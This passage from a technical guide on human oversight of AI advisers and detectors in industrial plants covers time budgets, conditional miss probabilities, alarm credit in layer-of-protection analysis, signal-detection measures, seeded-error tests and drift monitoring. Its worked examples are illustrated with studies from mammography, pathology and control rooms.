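To prevent harm from an AI error, a person has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, act, and bring the equipment to a safe state in time. A failure at any step can let the harm happen. If an operator succeeds at each of the first four steps 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the operator completes all four for only about 81% of errors.

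Adelard distinguishes between suspecting an error and confirming one, and between stopping the harm and removing its cause. An operator can therefore act on a suspicion before anyone confirms the error. In Case B, holding the plant steady might take a few minutes, while engineers might need weeks to find out why the adviser was wrong. However, some errors arouse no suspicion because a wrong output can look plausible.

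Adelard also describes three levels of human involvement. With a *human in command*, the AI acts only on request and performs only specified tasks. With a *human in the loop*, a person mediates all or key decisions, as the operator does in Case B. With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person supervises it and intervenes when necessary. In Case A, a driver who rides on a truck and can brake has this role.

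These levels differ in what happens if the person does nothing. In Case A, the truck keeps moving, whereas in Case B, an unconfirmed recommendation has no effect, although the plant may still need some other action. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, and suggests a human in command for more critical applications or a trial period.

### Time budgets

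A time budget compares the time a person needs with the time available. The conference paper *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* identifies the time a successful response requires, then the time for deciding and for acting. Process engineers call the time available the process safety time. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* uses it to determine the margin between the alarm and the point of no return.

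The budgets below use assumed times. In Case A, a worker comes into view three seconds before a collision. In Case B, a reactor is overheating, the adviser recommends the wrong response, and the operator has 30 minutes to lower the temperature.

| Step | Case A: driver | Case B: operator |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.5 s | 2 min |
| Diagnose | 0.3 s | 10 min |
| Decide | 0.2 s | 3 min |
| Act | 0.5 s | 2 min |
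| Reach a safe state | 1.0 s | 8 min |
| Total | 3.5 s | 25 min |
| Time available | 3.0 s | 30 min |

The driver is too late mainly because the first sign of a missed detection is that the truck doesn't brake when it should. A driver who brakes on seeing the worker, without waiting for the detector, might save a second and stop in time. But that driver is looking for workers in parallel with the detector, not overseeing it. A team could count this as a separate safeguard only if it had evidence that drivers keep looking ahead even though the truck normally brakes by itself.

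The operator in Case B has five minutes to spare if nothing else needs attention. If a proper check takes ten minutes, six recommendations an hour take up the whole shift. At twelve an hour, the operator can check only half of them and, without a way to identify the doubtful ones, will catch at most about half of the errors.

### The conditional miss probability

The contribution of oversight depends on how often the person misses an error that the AI has actually made:

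harmful error rate = P(AI wrong) × P(human misses it, given that the AI is wrong)

In Case B, the adviser is wrong in 1 of 200 recommendations. If the operator catches 80% of these errors, 1 in 1,000 recommendations is both wrong and accepted. If the operator catches 50%, the figure is 1 in 400. These are rates of accepted errors, not accidents, because a conventional shutdown system may still prevent an accident.

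An operator's overall accuracy cannot replace the conditional probability that the operator misses an error when the adviser makes one. An operator who confirms every recommendation without reading it makes the right decision 99.5% of the time, because the adviser is right that often. If an engineer entered the remaining 0.5% as the probability of a human miss, the formula would give 1 harmful error in 40,000 recommendations. The true rate is 1 in 200, because this operator catches none of the adviser's errors.

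The formula also leaves out the harm an overseer can cause. Suppose the operator catches and corrects 80% of the wrong recommendations, but sometimes replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong action. If this happens more than about once in 250 correct recommendations, the plant takes more wrong actions than it would by following every recommendation.

### What mammography shows about shared errors

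Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this problem for readers, the specialists who examine breast X-rays for cancer. The readers use software that marks suspicious areas. Strigini and colleagues write the probability that a reader misses a cancer as

P(reader misses) = P(reader misses, given software right) × P(software right) + P(reader misses, given software wrong) × P(software wrong)

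The second product is the harmful error rate from Case B. They illustrate the model with invented but realistic values:

| Type of cancer | Share of cancers | Software misses | Reader misses if software is right | Reader misses if software is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, the software misses 10.4% of these cancers and the readers miss 18.9%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 2.0% of the cancers. With the values in the table, both miss 4.8%, because the cancers that are hard for the software are also hard for the reader. The formula that Strigini and colleagues derive therefore includes a covariance term, which shows whether the software fails most often on the cases where its failure makes the most difference to the reader.

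In the same model, improving the software helps most on difficult cancers. Reducing its misses tenfold on easy cancers would lower the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are only a tenth of all cancers, would lower it to 17.1%. Even with perfect software, the miss rate would be 16.6% unless the readers also changed.

Real readers depended on the software even more than this example suggests. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo et al., 2004) reports that readers with the software made the right decision in 73% of all cases, but in only 21% of decisions on cancers that the software had left unmarked. Other readers, working without the software, were right in 46% of decisions on these cancers. The cancers were therefore difficult, and the software probably made readers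 worse at finding them. The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, and they chose an unusually large number of cancers that the software had missed, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary screening. But an engineer who used the overall error rate of 27% as the conditional term would have greatly underestimated the error rate on unmarked cancers, which was 79%.

Average results can hide this kind of harm. In an earlier trial with 50 readers, the software had no significant effect on average performance. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed the trial data with a new method because common assessment methods may miss ways computer aids make decisions worse.

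The same thing can happen in Case B. Suppose operators catch 90% of wrong recommendations during normal operation but only 30% during start-up, when they are busiest. If 60 of the adviser's 100 errors occur during start-up, operators miss 46 of the 100. Only 200 of the 20,000 recommendations concern start-up, so a test that spread 100 errors evenly across all recommendations would predict about 11 misses.

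### Credit for responding to an alarm

Process industries have long assigned failure probabilities to people. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. An operator's response to an alarm can be one of those safeguards.

*Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, gives 0.1 per demand as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. Teams therefore usually can't claim a lower probability than 0.1, although 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with regular review. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies assume that alarms don't reduce risk at all, while others assume they reduce it by a factor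 of 100.

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard related to IEC 61508, sets stricter requirements for larger claims of risk reduction. *A systematic approach to addressing human factors issues for SIL determination studies*, by Embrey and Raj, quotes its guidance, which calls for a documented response, enough time and a trained operator. If a team claims a risk reduction of more than a factor of 10, the whole chain has to meet the standard, from the sensor through the alarm and the operator to the equipment that ends the hazard.

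In a presentation, HSE's laboratory (HSL, 2016) includes operator actions in the ordinary control system, which can be credited with a risk reduction factor of less than 10 as a layer of protection. This suggests that a team cannot claim one factor of 10 for the control system and another for the operator who works through it.

The alarm equipment also limits how much risk reduction can be claimed for operator response. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates that the hardware contributes 0.045 to the failure probability with an ordinary control system and 0.024 with SIL-rated equipment. To keep the total at 0.1 with the ordinary hardware, the operator can fail in only about 6% of cases. Neither type of hardware allows a total of 0.01, even if the operator never fails.

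With a miss probability of 0.1, the operator in Case B would accept a wrong recommendation only once in every 2,000 recommendations. But responding to an alarm is easier than catching wrong advice, because an alarm signals that something needs attention, whereas a wrong recommendation may look just like a correct one. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen et al., 2024), a report for Norway's offshore regulator, notes that an AI system may meet a situation it was not trained for without any alarm sounding. The plant therefore needs its own evidence before it can use 0.1 as the probability that an operator misses wrong advice.

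### How human reliability analysis reaches its figures

Embrey and Raj trace the figure of 0.1 for a response within 20 minutes to a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann, which dealt with a single alarm in the nuclear industry. Chemical plants often have many more alarms, so the figure may not suit them.

Human reliability analysis estimates an error probability for a particular task. Analysts break the task into steps, list how each step can go wrong, and assess the conditions that make errors more likely, such as time pressure, distractions and poor training. In the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), they rate each condition from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and calculate a weighted average, called the index. Embrey and Raj then convert the index into a probability:

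log₁₀(error probability) = −3 × index − 1

In one example, an operator might omit an action while unloading a ship. Seven equally weighted conditions give an index of 0.54, which yields an error probability of 0.0025.

This result looks more precise than it is. The formula assumes an error probability of 0.0001 under the best conditions and 0.1 under the worst. If people always failed under the worst conditions, the same ratings would give an error probability of 0.007, almost three times as high. Embrey and Raj say the relationship between ratings and error probability should ideally come from data in the same field, so a plant using the method for AI advice would need to observe operators checking such advice.

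Errors in these estimates are common. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, HSE reviewed studies of protection against overfilled tanks. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* lists several failings, including over-optimistic human error probabilities and double-counting the benefit of human tasks. Only three of the 15 assessments in the review used a formal method of human reliability analysis, according to Embrey and Raj.

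A second person adds less protection than simple multiplication suggests. For two possible human errors with probabilities *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, Embrey and Raj give the probability of both as

(1 − β) × *Q*₁ × *Q*₂ + β × *Q*₁

Here β is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the second always follows the first. Suppose an operator and a supervisor each miss 20% of the adviser's errors. If they work independently, 4% of the adviser's errors get past both of them. If β is 0.5, perhaps because the supervisor trusts the operator's judgement, 12% do.

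### When the operator relies on the same information

An alarm earns no credit as a safeguard if it depends on whatever caused the problem. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, gives the example of a plant that draws liquid from spherical tanks. The hazard arises when an operator relying on the level indication fails to switch away from a nearly empty tank in time. The low-level alarm linked to that indication earns no credit because it is "part of the cause". An alarm from the safety system's own level transmitter may earn credit if the operator acts quickly enough, since it leaves more than an hour to switch tanks.

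In Case B, a faulty sensor may give wrong data to both the adviser and the operator's screen. When the operator checks the advice against the screen reading, the two agree, so the check does not reveal the fault. Markussen and colleagues likewise warn that poor data can impair both the software's decisions and the operator's.

The formula for two human errors can also describe this situation. Suppose 30% of the adviser's errors come from shared data, and the operator misses all of these and 10% of the others. The conditional miss probability is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37, and the operator accepts a wrong recommendation about once in 540 recommendations instead of once in 2,000. This error rate would be higher still if the adviser also summarised the plant's condition for the operator, because the summary could repeat the mistake behind the recommendation.

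### Objections to relying on people

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but expect people to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. Operators get little practice in the ordinary task but have to handle the most difficult situations. They also have to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. In Case A, for example, a detector at its limit of 10⁻⁴ misses someone on any one truck about once every two and a half years.

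A more reliable AI can make this problem worse. Strigini and colleagues mention that users may unconsciously become less attentive as a tool improves. If developers halve the adviser's error rate in Case B to 1 in 400, but the operator's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the rate of accepted errors rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. Adelard adds that companies may introduce AI to increase throughput or employ less skilled staff, which both leave the operator less able to find errors.

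Critics also argue that the human serves as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had no real chance to prevent. If the operator in Case B has two minutes for a check that takes ten, the log will show after an accident that the operator confirmed the recommendation, even though the confirmation did little to reduce the risk. This criticism is convincing wherever operators have too little time for the check, however the law assigns responsibility.

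Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work at the energy company Equinor, make a related criticism in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, a paper for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL. They object that proposals for managing AI risk rely too much on people as "the ultimate barrier" and assume that human oversight is possible and feasible. They still want people in safety systems, and their own approach counts operators' safety-critical tasks among a plant's barriers and assesses them in the context of a particular site. Their objection is therefore a good reason to verify oversight rather than abandon it.

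### Conditions under which oversight reduces risk

Oversight can reduce risk if the overseer has enough time, independent information, the authority to intervene and the skill to recognise an error. In Case B, operators who meet these conditions could plausibly catch 80% of errors, but only measurements of the site's own operators can confirm such a figure.

The time budget has to be sufficient at the busiest point of a shift, not just on average. A plant can add staff during start-up or reduce the number of recommendations, for example by letting the adviser respond only to requests.

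Independent information can come from a separate sensor or, as Markussen and colleagues suggest, from comparing the AI's result with one from another technology. The order in which the operator sees the information also matters. Strigini and colleagues describe a procedure in which readers examine the X-rays alone before looking at the software's marks. They doubt that readers always follow it, so a control room could enforce the same order by hiding the adviser's recommendation until the operator has recorded a diagnosis. There may not be time for this in an urgent case.

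Operators also need permission to reject the AI's advice or hold the plant steady without first proving that the AI is wrong. Adelard wants them to challenge the system whenever they feel it necessary, even if an investigation later finds no fault. If every needless hold leads to a reprimand, operators will probably wait for stronger evidence and use up the time they need to act.

Markussen and colleagues consider an operator's deep insight into the process more important in most cases than knowing how the AI works. Even an expert may overlook a small deviation, which is dangerous if the plant runs close to its limits. For safety-related alarms, HSE cites guidance that requires a simple written response for each alarm, training in that response, and verification of the workload and performance that the plant claims. The same requirements would suit operators who check AI advice.

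None of this gives the driver in Case A the missing half-second, but people can still reduce the risk there by acting before an encounter begins. For instance, encounters in fog from the cold store can use up half the error limit. If a floor supervisor stopped the trucks before 80% of these encounters, the rest would use up only a tenth of the limit. The supervisor would have minutes to act.

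## Measuring whether overseers catch AI errors

If a plant relies on its operators to catch 80% of the adviser's errors, it has to test whether they do, as it would test a scanner. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers that including a human is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful outcomes, often because organisations implement oversight badly or the person lacks control over the system. A training certificate is also weak evidence, because it does not show how many errors an operator catches.

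### Setting up the test

The team has to define in advance which errors count, how quickly operators must catch them and how many they may miss. In Case B, the team could count a recommendation as wrong if following it would take the reactor above its temperature limit. Of the 30 minutes available, the operator needs two to act and the reactor needs eight to cool down, so the operator has to reject the advice within 20 minutes. To meet the risk target of at most 1 accepted error per 1,000 recommendations, operators may miss at most 20% of the adviser's errors.

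Each recommendation in the test then has one of four outcomes:

| | Operator rejects it in time | Operator accepts it or reacts too late |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | Hit | Miss |
| Right recommendation | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The team should divide misses by the number of wrong recommendations and false alarms by the number of right ones. It should also record individual response times, because a good average can hide a few people who reacted far too late.

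### Sensitivity and response threshold

An operator can catch more errors by rejecting more advice. Signal detection theory separates this willingness to reject from the ability to tell wrong advice from right. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

The theory assumes that each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the operator. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The operator rejects everything above some level of suspicion, which is the response threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups:

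*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The threshold is

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive *c* means that the operator is reluctant to reject advice. Suppose three groups in Case B take the same test, and the plant then applies their rates to 20,000 recommendations with 100 errors:

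| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* | Errors caught | Needless rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 80 | 1,990 |
| Night shift | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 90 | 3,980 |
| Trainees | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 90 | 11,940 |

The night shift catches more errors than the day shift but is no better at telling them from correct advice. The trainees match the night shift's hit rate only by rejecting most of the advice. They need more training or better independent information. A change in instructions could make the day shift as cautious as the night shift.

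The formula assumes that both groups of recommendations follow normal curves of equal width. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which deals with recommendations that come with explanations, uses A′, a measure that does not need normal curves. The formula also fails for perfect scores, because z of 100% is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. A group that catches 14 errors out of 14 then has a hit rate of 96.7%. This correction makes the calculation possible, but 96.7% is not a confidence limit, and 14 errors can support only a much weaker claim.

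### Rare errors are harder to catch

The best threshold depends on how common errors are. Suppose the day shift considers a needless rejection as bad as a missed error. If half the recommendations in a test are wrong, its best threshold catches 86% of the errors. If 1 in 200 is wrong, the best threshold for the same sensitivity catches only about 8%, because nearly all the recommendations that look suspicious are right. The day shift's actual threshold, which catches 80%, makes sense at the 1-in-200 error rate only if a missed error is about 125 times as bad as a needless rejection. That may well be true in a process plant, but operators have to know how much worse a missed error is.

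Real people also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Later experiments linked most of this effect to a shift in the threshold for reporting a tool. The volunteers were not plant operators, and a picture is simpler than a recommendation, so the figures do not carry over to Case B. But the effect is a clear reason to distrust a test in which half the recommendations are wrong, because overseers may miss more errors when errors are rare.

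### How many errors a test needs

The formula for a detector test without misses also applies to operators. If operators catch all 14 errors in a test, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the operators' miss rate is at most 20%. The table gives the number of errors needed for other miss-rate limits.

| Limit on miss rate | Errors needed, no miss | Errors needed, one miss allowed | Recommendations until enough natural errors occur (no miss) |
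|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 2,800 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 5,800 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 11,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 59,800 |

Collecting 2,800 recommendations at six an hour would take nearly 60 eight-hour shifts. Experts would also have to check every one, because the log may not show an error that both the adviser and the operator missed. Large studies can also contain few AI errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, but the AI's prediction was wrong in only about 120 of them (2.3%).

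As with the detector, good operators are more likely to pass a test that allows one miss. Operators who miss 5% of errors on average have a 49% chance of catching all 14 but a 70% chance of missing at most one of 22.

These figures also assume that each error is an independent trial, which is wrong if all the errors go to the same person. Suppose eight of a plant's ten operators catch every error and two catch none. The average miss rate is 20%, yet a randomly chosen operator has an 80% chance of catching all 14 errors. If each error instead goes to an operator chosen at random, the chance that all 14 are caught is 4.4%, as the formula assumes. A team in a small plant has to test the same people repeatedly, so it should report each operator's result as well as the total. The errors also have to differ, because 14 versions of one stuck sensor show little about how operators handle a wrong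 diagnosis.

### Seeded errors

A plant can avoid the wait by inserting errors itself. Airport security has long done this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. The screener learns immediately afterwards that the weapon was artificial, and the software records whether the screener found it.

In Case B, the software would occasionally replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. If the operator confirmed the wrong one, the software would block the command, reveal the test and show the correct recommendation. Since the team knows which recommendations it changed, nobody has to review thousands of others to find the errors.

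The seeded errors should be rare enough that they barely change the operator's expectations. An operator who sees 1,000 recommendations a month meets about five natural errors, so one seeded error a month makes little difference. A plant with 20 such operators would collect 20 results in the first month. If the operators caught all 20 seeded errors, the plant could claim a miss rate of at most 14% for errors of that kind.

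That last condition is the main weakness of the method. Suppose half of the adviser's natural errors are obvious and half are subtle, and operators catch 95% of the obvious ones but only 50% of the subtle ones. A test seeded only with obvious errors would give a miss rate of 5%, while the real rate is 27.5%, well above the limit. The team can reduce this risk by seeding errors that the adviser made in earlier tests, in the proportions in which they occurred. When natural errors come to light, the team can also check whether operators caught them about as often as seeded ones.

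Telling operators that they missed a seeded error will probably make them check the next recommendations more carefully. This is good for safety, but the measured miss rate then applies only while the programme continues.

### Simulator drills

Some errors are too dangerous to seed in a running plant, such as a faulty sensor reading that misleads both the adviser and the operator. A seeded error that changes only the recommendation is much easier to catch, because the correct reading stays on the screen. Falsifying the screen as well could hide a real emergency, so this test belongs in a simulator. Tests during start-up or an alarm also belong there, because seeded errors would distract operators who are already busy.

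*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024), a presentation from the Halden research centre in Norway, lists automation failures that a team could use to design such drills. Besides simple faults such as wrong output or a loss of power, the list includes automation that hides a failed component, works against another automatic system, or operates outside its design limits without detecting that it is doing so. The presentation also cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the automation followed its design but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. To study how operators handle these systemic failures, Halden tests one operator at a time on a small reactor simulator. This makes it easier to attribute a miss to a person, but leaves out colleagues who might have caught the error.

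Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong. A team can reduce this expectation by running long, uneventful sessions and including errors in drills that officially concern something else. It can also compare the catch rate in drills with the catch rate for errors of the same type seeded in the plant. If operators catch 95% in drills and 70% in the plant, the safety calculation should use 70%.

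### AI support in control-room experiments

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues tested AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some irrelevant. Of the 48 volunteers, mostly chemical-engineering students, 23 used on-screen procedures alone and 25 used them with an AI system that diagnosed faults and recommended actions. The researchers compared how long 21 people from each group took to begin the required response.

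| Scenario | Average without AI | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails | 276 s | 107 s |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s |
| Temperature control fails | 190 s | 117 s (difference not significant) |

The averages don't show how widely participants' times varied. In the pressure scenario, the standard deviation with AI was 131 seconds, larger than the average of 107 seconds, so some participants must have been much slower than average. Plant managers would need to know how many participants missed their plant's deadline.

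The researchers also interrupted the scenarios to ask participants what the plant was doing and what would happen next. The group with AI scored significantly lower on these questions, although questionnaires after each scenario showed no difference in how well participants thought they had understood the situation. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the system. This is worrying for oversight because operators who know less about the plant are less able to recognise bad advice, and they may not realise that they know less.

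The experiment did not measure whether participants caught wrong advice. In the nitrogen scenario, the AI first attributed the problem to a control valve, then identified the real fault when it checked again ten seconds later. With a longer delay before the correction, this scenario could have tested whether participants noticed the error.

In a follow-up with 41 participants, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*) found significantly smaller pupils in the group with AI and interpret this as a lower mental load. Differences in pulse and skin response were not significant. A lower load is welcome if operators use the spare capacity to check the AI's advice, but it could also mean that they think less about the plant. Which of these happened cannot be determined from pupil size.

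### What people do with wrong advice

The best evidence on how people respond to wrong AI advice comes from outside industry. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to recognising deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and rejected its answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

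These people rejected 80% of the incorrect advice they disagreed with, which is the figure Case B needs, but they also rejected 66% of the correct advice they disagreed with. This gives a *d*′ of only 0.43, as they mostly kept their own opinion regardless of who was right. The 80% also excludes cases where the person had already made the same error as the AI. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, but wrong and in disagreement with the person in only 13%, so in roughly four out of ten of its errors there was no disagreement to alert anyone.

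The lung pathology study found the same pattern among experts. When the AI's prediction was wrong, the pathologists' final diagnosis was right in only 26 of about 120 observations and matched the AI's error in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12, a correct diagnosis became wrong with AI assistance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, therefore explains a small part of the misses. A safety calculation has to count all of them, because an error the pathologist had also made unaided does as much harm as one copied from the AI. Automation bias is still a concern, because the 12 make up at least 30% of the observations in this group that the pathologists had got right unaided.

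Published rates of automation bias often look much lower because researchers divide by a different total. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong AI advice led an expert to reverse a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so 7% is not the probability that an expert accepts an error. Time pressure did not change this rate but made the resulting errors larger. A plant should therefore record how serious missed errors are as well as how many there are.

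Training may help people reject wrong AI advice without helping them accept correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy West Point with the general public. The cadets followed wrong advice less often (3.9% versus 9.0%), but the study found no similar reduction in their reluctance to follow correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In signal detection terms, the cadets may have differed from the public in threshold, sensitivity, or both.

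### When the combination does worse

Ringstad and colleagues ask whether to compare a human-AI team with the AI alone, the human alone, or both. A plant needs results for the team, the AI and the human, because the team can perform worse than either one working alone.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts changed their answers to the 25% question in 67 assessments after seeing the AI's estimate. They corrected 29 errors and introduced 38, so they would have done better on this question to keep their first answers. By contrast, Berger and colleagues' figures suggest that people would have done better to follow the AI when they disagreed with it. Disagreements made up about 34% of all cases. People who saw the AI's advice ended up right in about half of these, but would have been right in about 62% if they had always followed it.

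Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In their calculations from the recorded judgements, this procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people AI advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

For Case B, the gain in average accuracy is misleading. When the AI was wrong, the procedure produced the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than people who saw the advice, because the second person often made the same error as the AI. It did better overall because the AI was right far more often than wrong. The less accurate arrangement may be a reasonable choice for a plant where one accepted error can cause an accident, if it lets fewer AI errors through. Requiring both people to agree before anyone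 acts on the AI's advice would be even safer, provided that holding the plant steady is safe.

### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Berger and colleagues examined explanations, which designers often hope will help people recognise bad advice, in 16 experimental conditions covering another 50,390 decisions. Separate judgements with a tiebreaker were still more accurate than explained advice in 11 of them. Explained advice did better only when people had to recognise fake hotel reviews, a task they got right just 51% of the time without AI. Expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with the advice alone.

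An explanation can be wrong and still sound convincing. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines errors in explanations that a language model writes about another AI system. The paper assumes that a well-written false explanation misleads operators, acknowledges that nobody has tested this in its setting, and suggests a study with about ten participants. A study of that size could show whether people are fooled at all, but it could not measure the miss rate precisely. If five of ten people spotted a false explanation, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

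The reason for displaying the AI adviser's uncertainty is clearer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that people may make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Suppose operators in Case B can check only 10% of 20,000 recommendations and catch 80% of the errors among those they check. If the AI makes 100 errors and its confidence scores are uninformative, they catch about 8 and accept about 92. If a less accurate AI makes 200 errors, but 180 of them are among the 10% of recommendations with the lowest confidence, operators who check that 10% catch 144 errors and accept 56.

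This advantage depends on operators checking the flagged cases. They may also become less careful with the other 90%, which here contain 20 errors. To find out, a plant could run the same seeded errors with and without the display, and give some of the wrong recommendations high confidence. If the display helps, *d*′ should rise. If the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise together but *d*′ does not, the display has only made operators more suspicious.

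### What carries over to industrial operators

Some control-room evidence comes from professionals. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports a 1991 experiment at Halden in which nuclear operators diagnosed faults better with an expert system, a program that applies written rules. This supports giving operators good advice, but the experiment did not measure how often they fail to catch bad advice from a trained model.

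Students are easier to recruit than professionals. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a formaldehyde-plant experiment with 92 participants, split equally between four levels of support. They were mostly master's students, with an average age of 25. Students can show whether a display is confusing or whether support speeds up a response. But they lack the years of plant experience that might help an operator notice that a plausible recommendation is wrong. They also haven't received years of good advice, which might teach an operator to stop checking. It is therefore hard to predict whether students would miss more or fewer errors than professionals.

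Researchers at the US nuclear regulator, NRC, ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. Other industries could copy this sequence. For Case B, students could help the team find seeded errors that are too obvious and fix unclear instructions. The team would then measure the miss rate with the plant's own operators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so even professionals from another plant would be a poor substitute.

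## Monitoring in service and re-verifying after changes

A measured miss rate may become wrong within months, even if nobody changes the software. Dust and scratches degrade the camera images, and managers move the shelves. Workers who have learned that the trucks always stop may start to step out when the trucks are closer. Adelard considers AI components more sensitive to such changes than conventional software, because they tend to perform best on the inputs that were most common in their training data. Developers can make a component more resilient by training it on a wider range of conditions, but this may reduce its accuracy under the site's current conditions.

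### Changes in the inputs and in the correct answer

Drift can affect the inputs, the correct outputs or both. If *x* is an input and *y* the correct output, virtual drift is a change in P(*x*), the probability of each input. Real drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the probability that each output is correct for a given input. In Case A, a new shelving layout that makes more people crouch causes virtual drift, because crouching people appear more often in the detector's inputs but should still be detected as people. In Case B, a new catalyst might make a previously harmless reactor temperature of 180 °C dangerous. This is real drift, because the correct advice for the same readings has changed.

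According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a team without labels can detect virtual drift, alone or mixed with real drift, but not real drift alone. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which deals with models that rank shares, states this limit as a theorem. If only the correct answers change, the inputs look the same as before. So do a fixed model's scores, because they depend only on the inputs, and no statistic calculated from the scores can reveal the change better than chance. The adviser in Case B could therefore be wrong far more often after a change of catalyst while showing its usual confidence.

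Virtual drift is easier to detect, but the size of a change in the inputs does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. Suppose 10% of the detector's reports normally have a score between 0.5 and 0.7. If 11% of the next 10,000 reports do, the difference is more than three standard errors, yet the cause may be a harmless new style of safety vest. If encounters in fog rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, they could use up the detector's whole error limit, yet the rise from 10 to 20 such encounters a year across the fleet would hardly show in a general comparison of images.

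*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) identifies false alarms as the main drawback of drift detectors that work without labels, because these detectors have difficulty telling noise from a real change. It proposes a two-stage test that requests labels only when the first stage detects possible drift. This suits a warehouse, where reviewers can label a few hundred recordings after a warning but can't label every recording throughout the year.

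Counting errors is not a reliable way to identify drift either. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the connection between a model's errors and real drift "rather vague" and considers error-based methods generally unsuitable for monitoring. That objection is fair if the aim is to detect changes in the surroundings. But a safety team mainly needs to know whether the detector still meets its limit, and the number of misses is the right measure of that, whatever caused them.

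### An alarm rule for the fleet

A fleet exactly at its limit of 10⁻⁴ has 20 misses a year, or five a quarter on average. The number varies by chance. If misses are independent and their average is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* misses in a quarter follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

The table gives the probability that a quarter's count reaches the alarm level.

| Alarm at | Fleet at its limit (5 misses) | Miss rate doubled (10) | Miss rate tripled (15) |
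|---|---|---|---|
| 8 misses | 13% | 78% | 98% |
| 10 misses | 3% | 54% | 93% |
| 12 misses | 0.5% | 30% | 82% |

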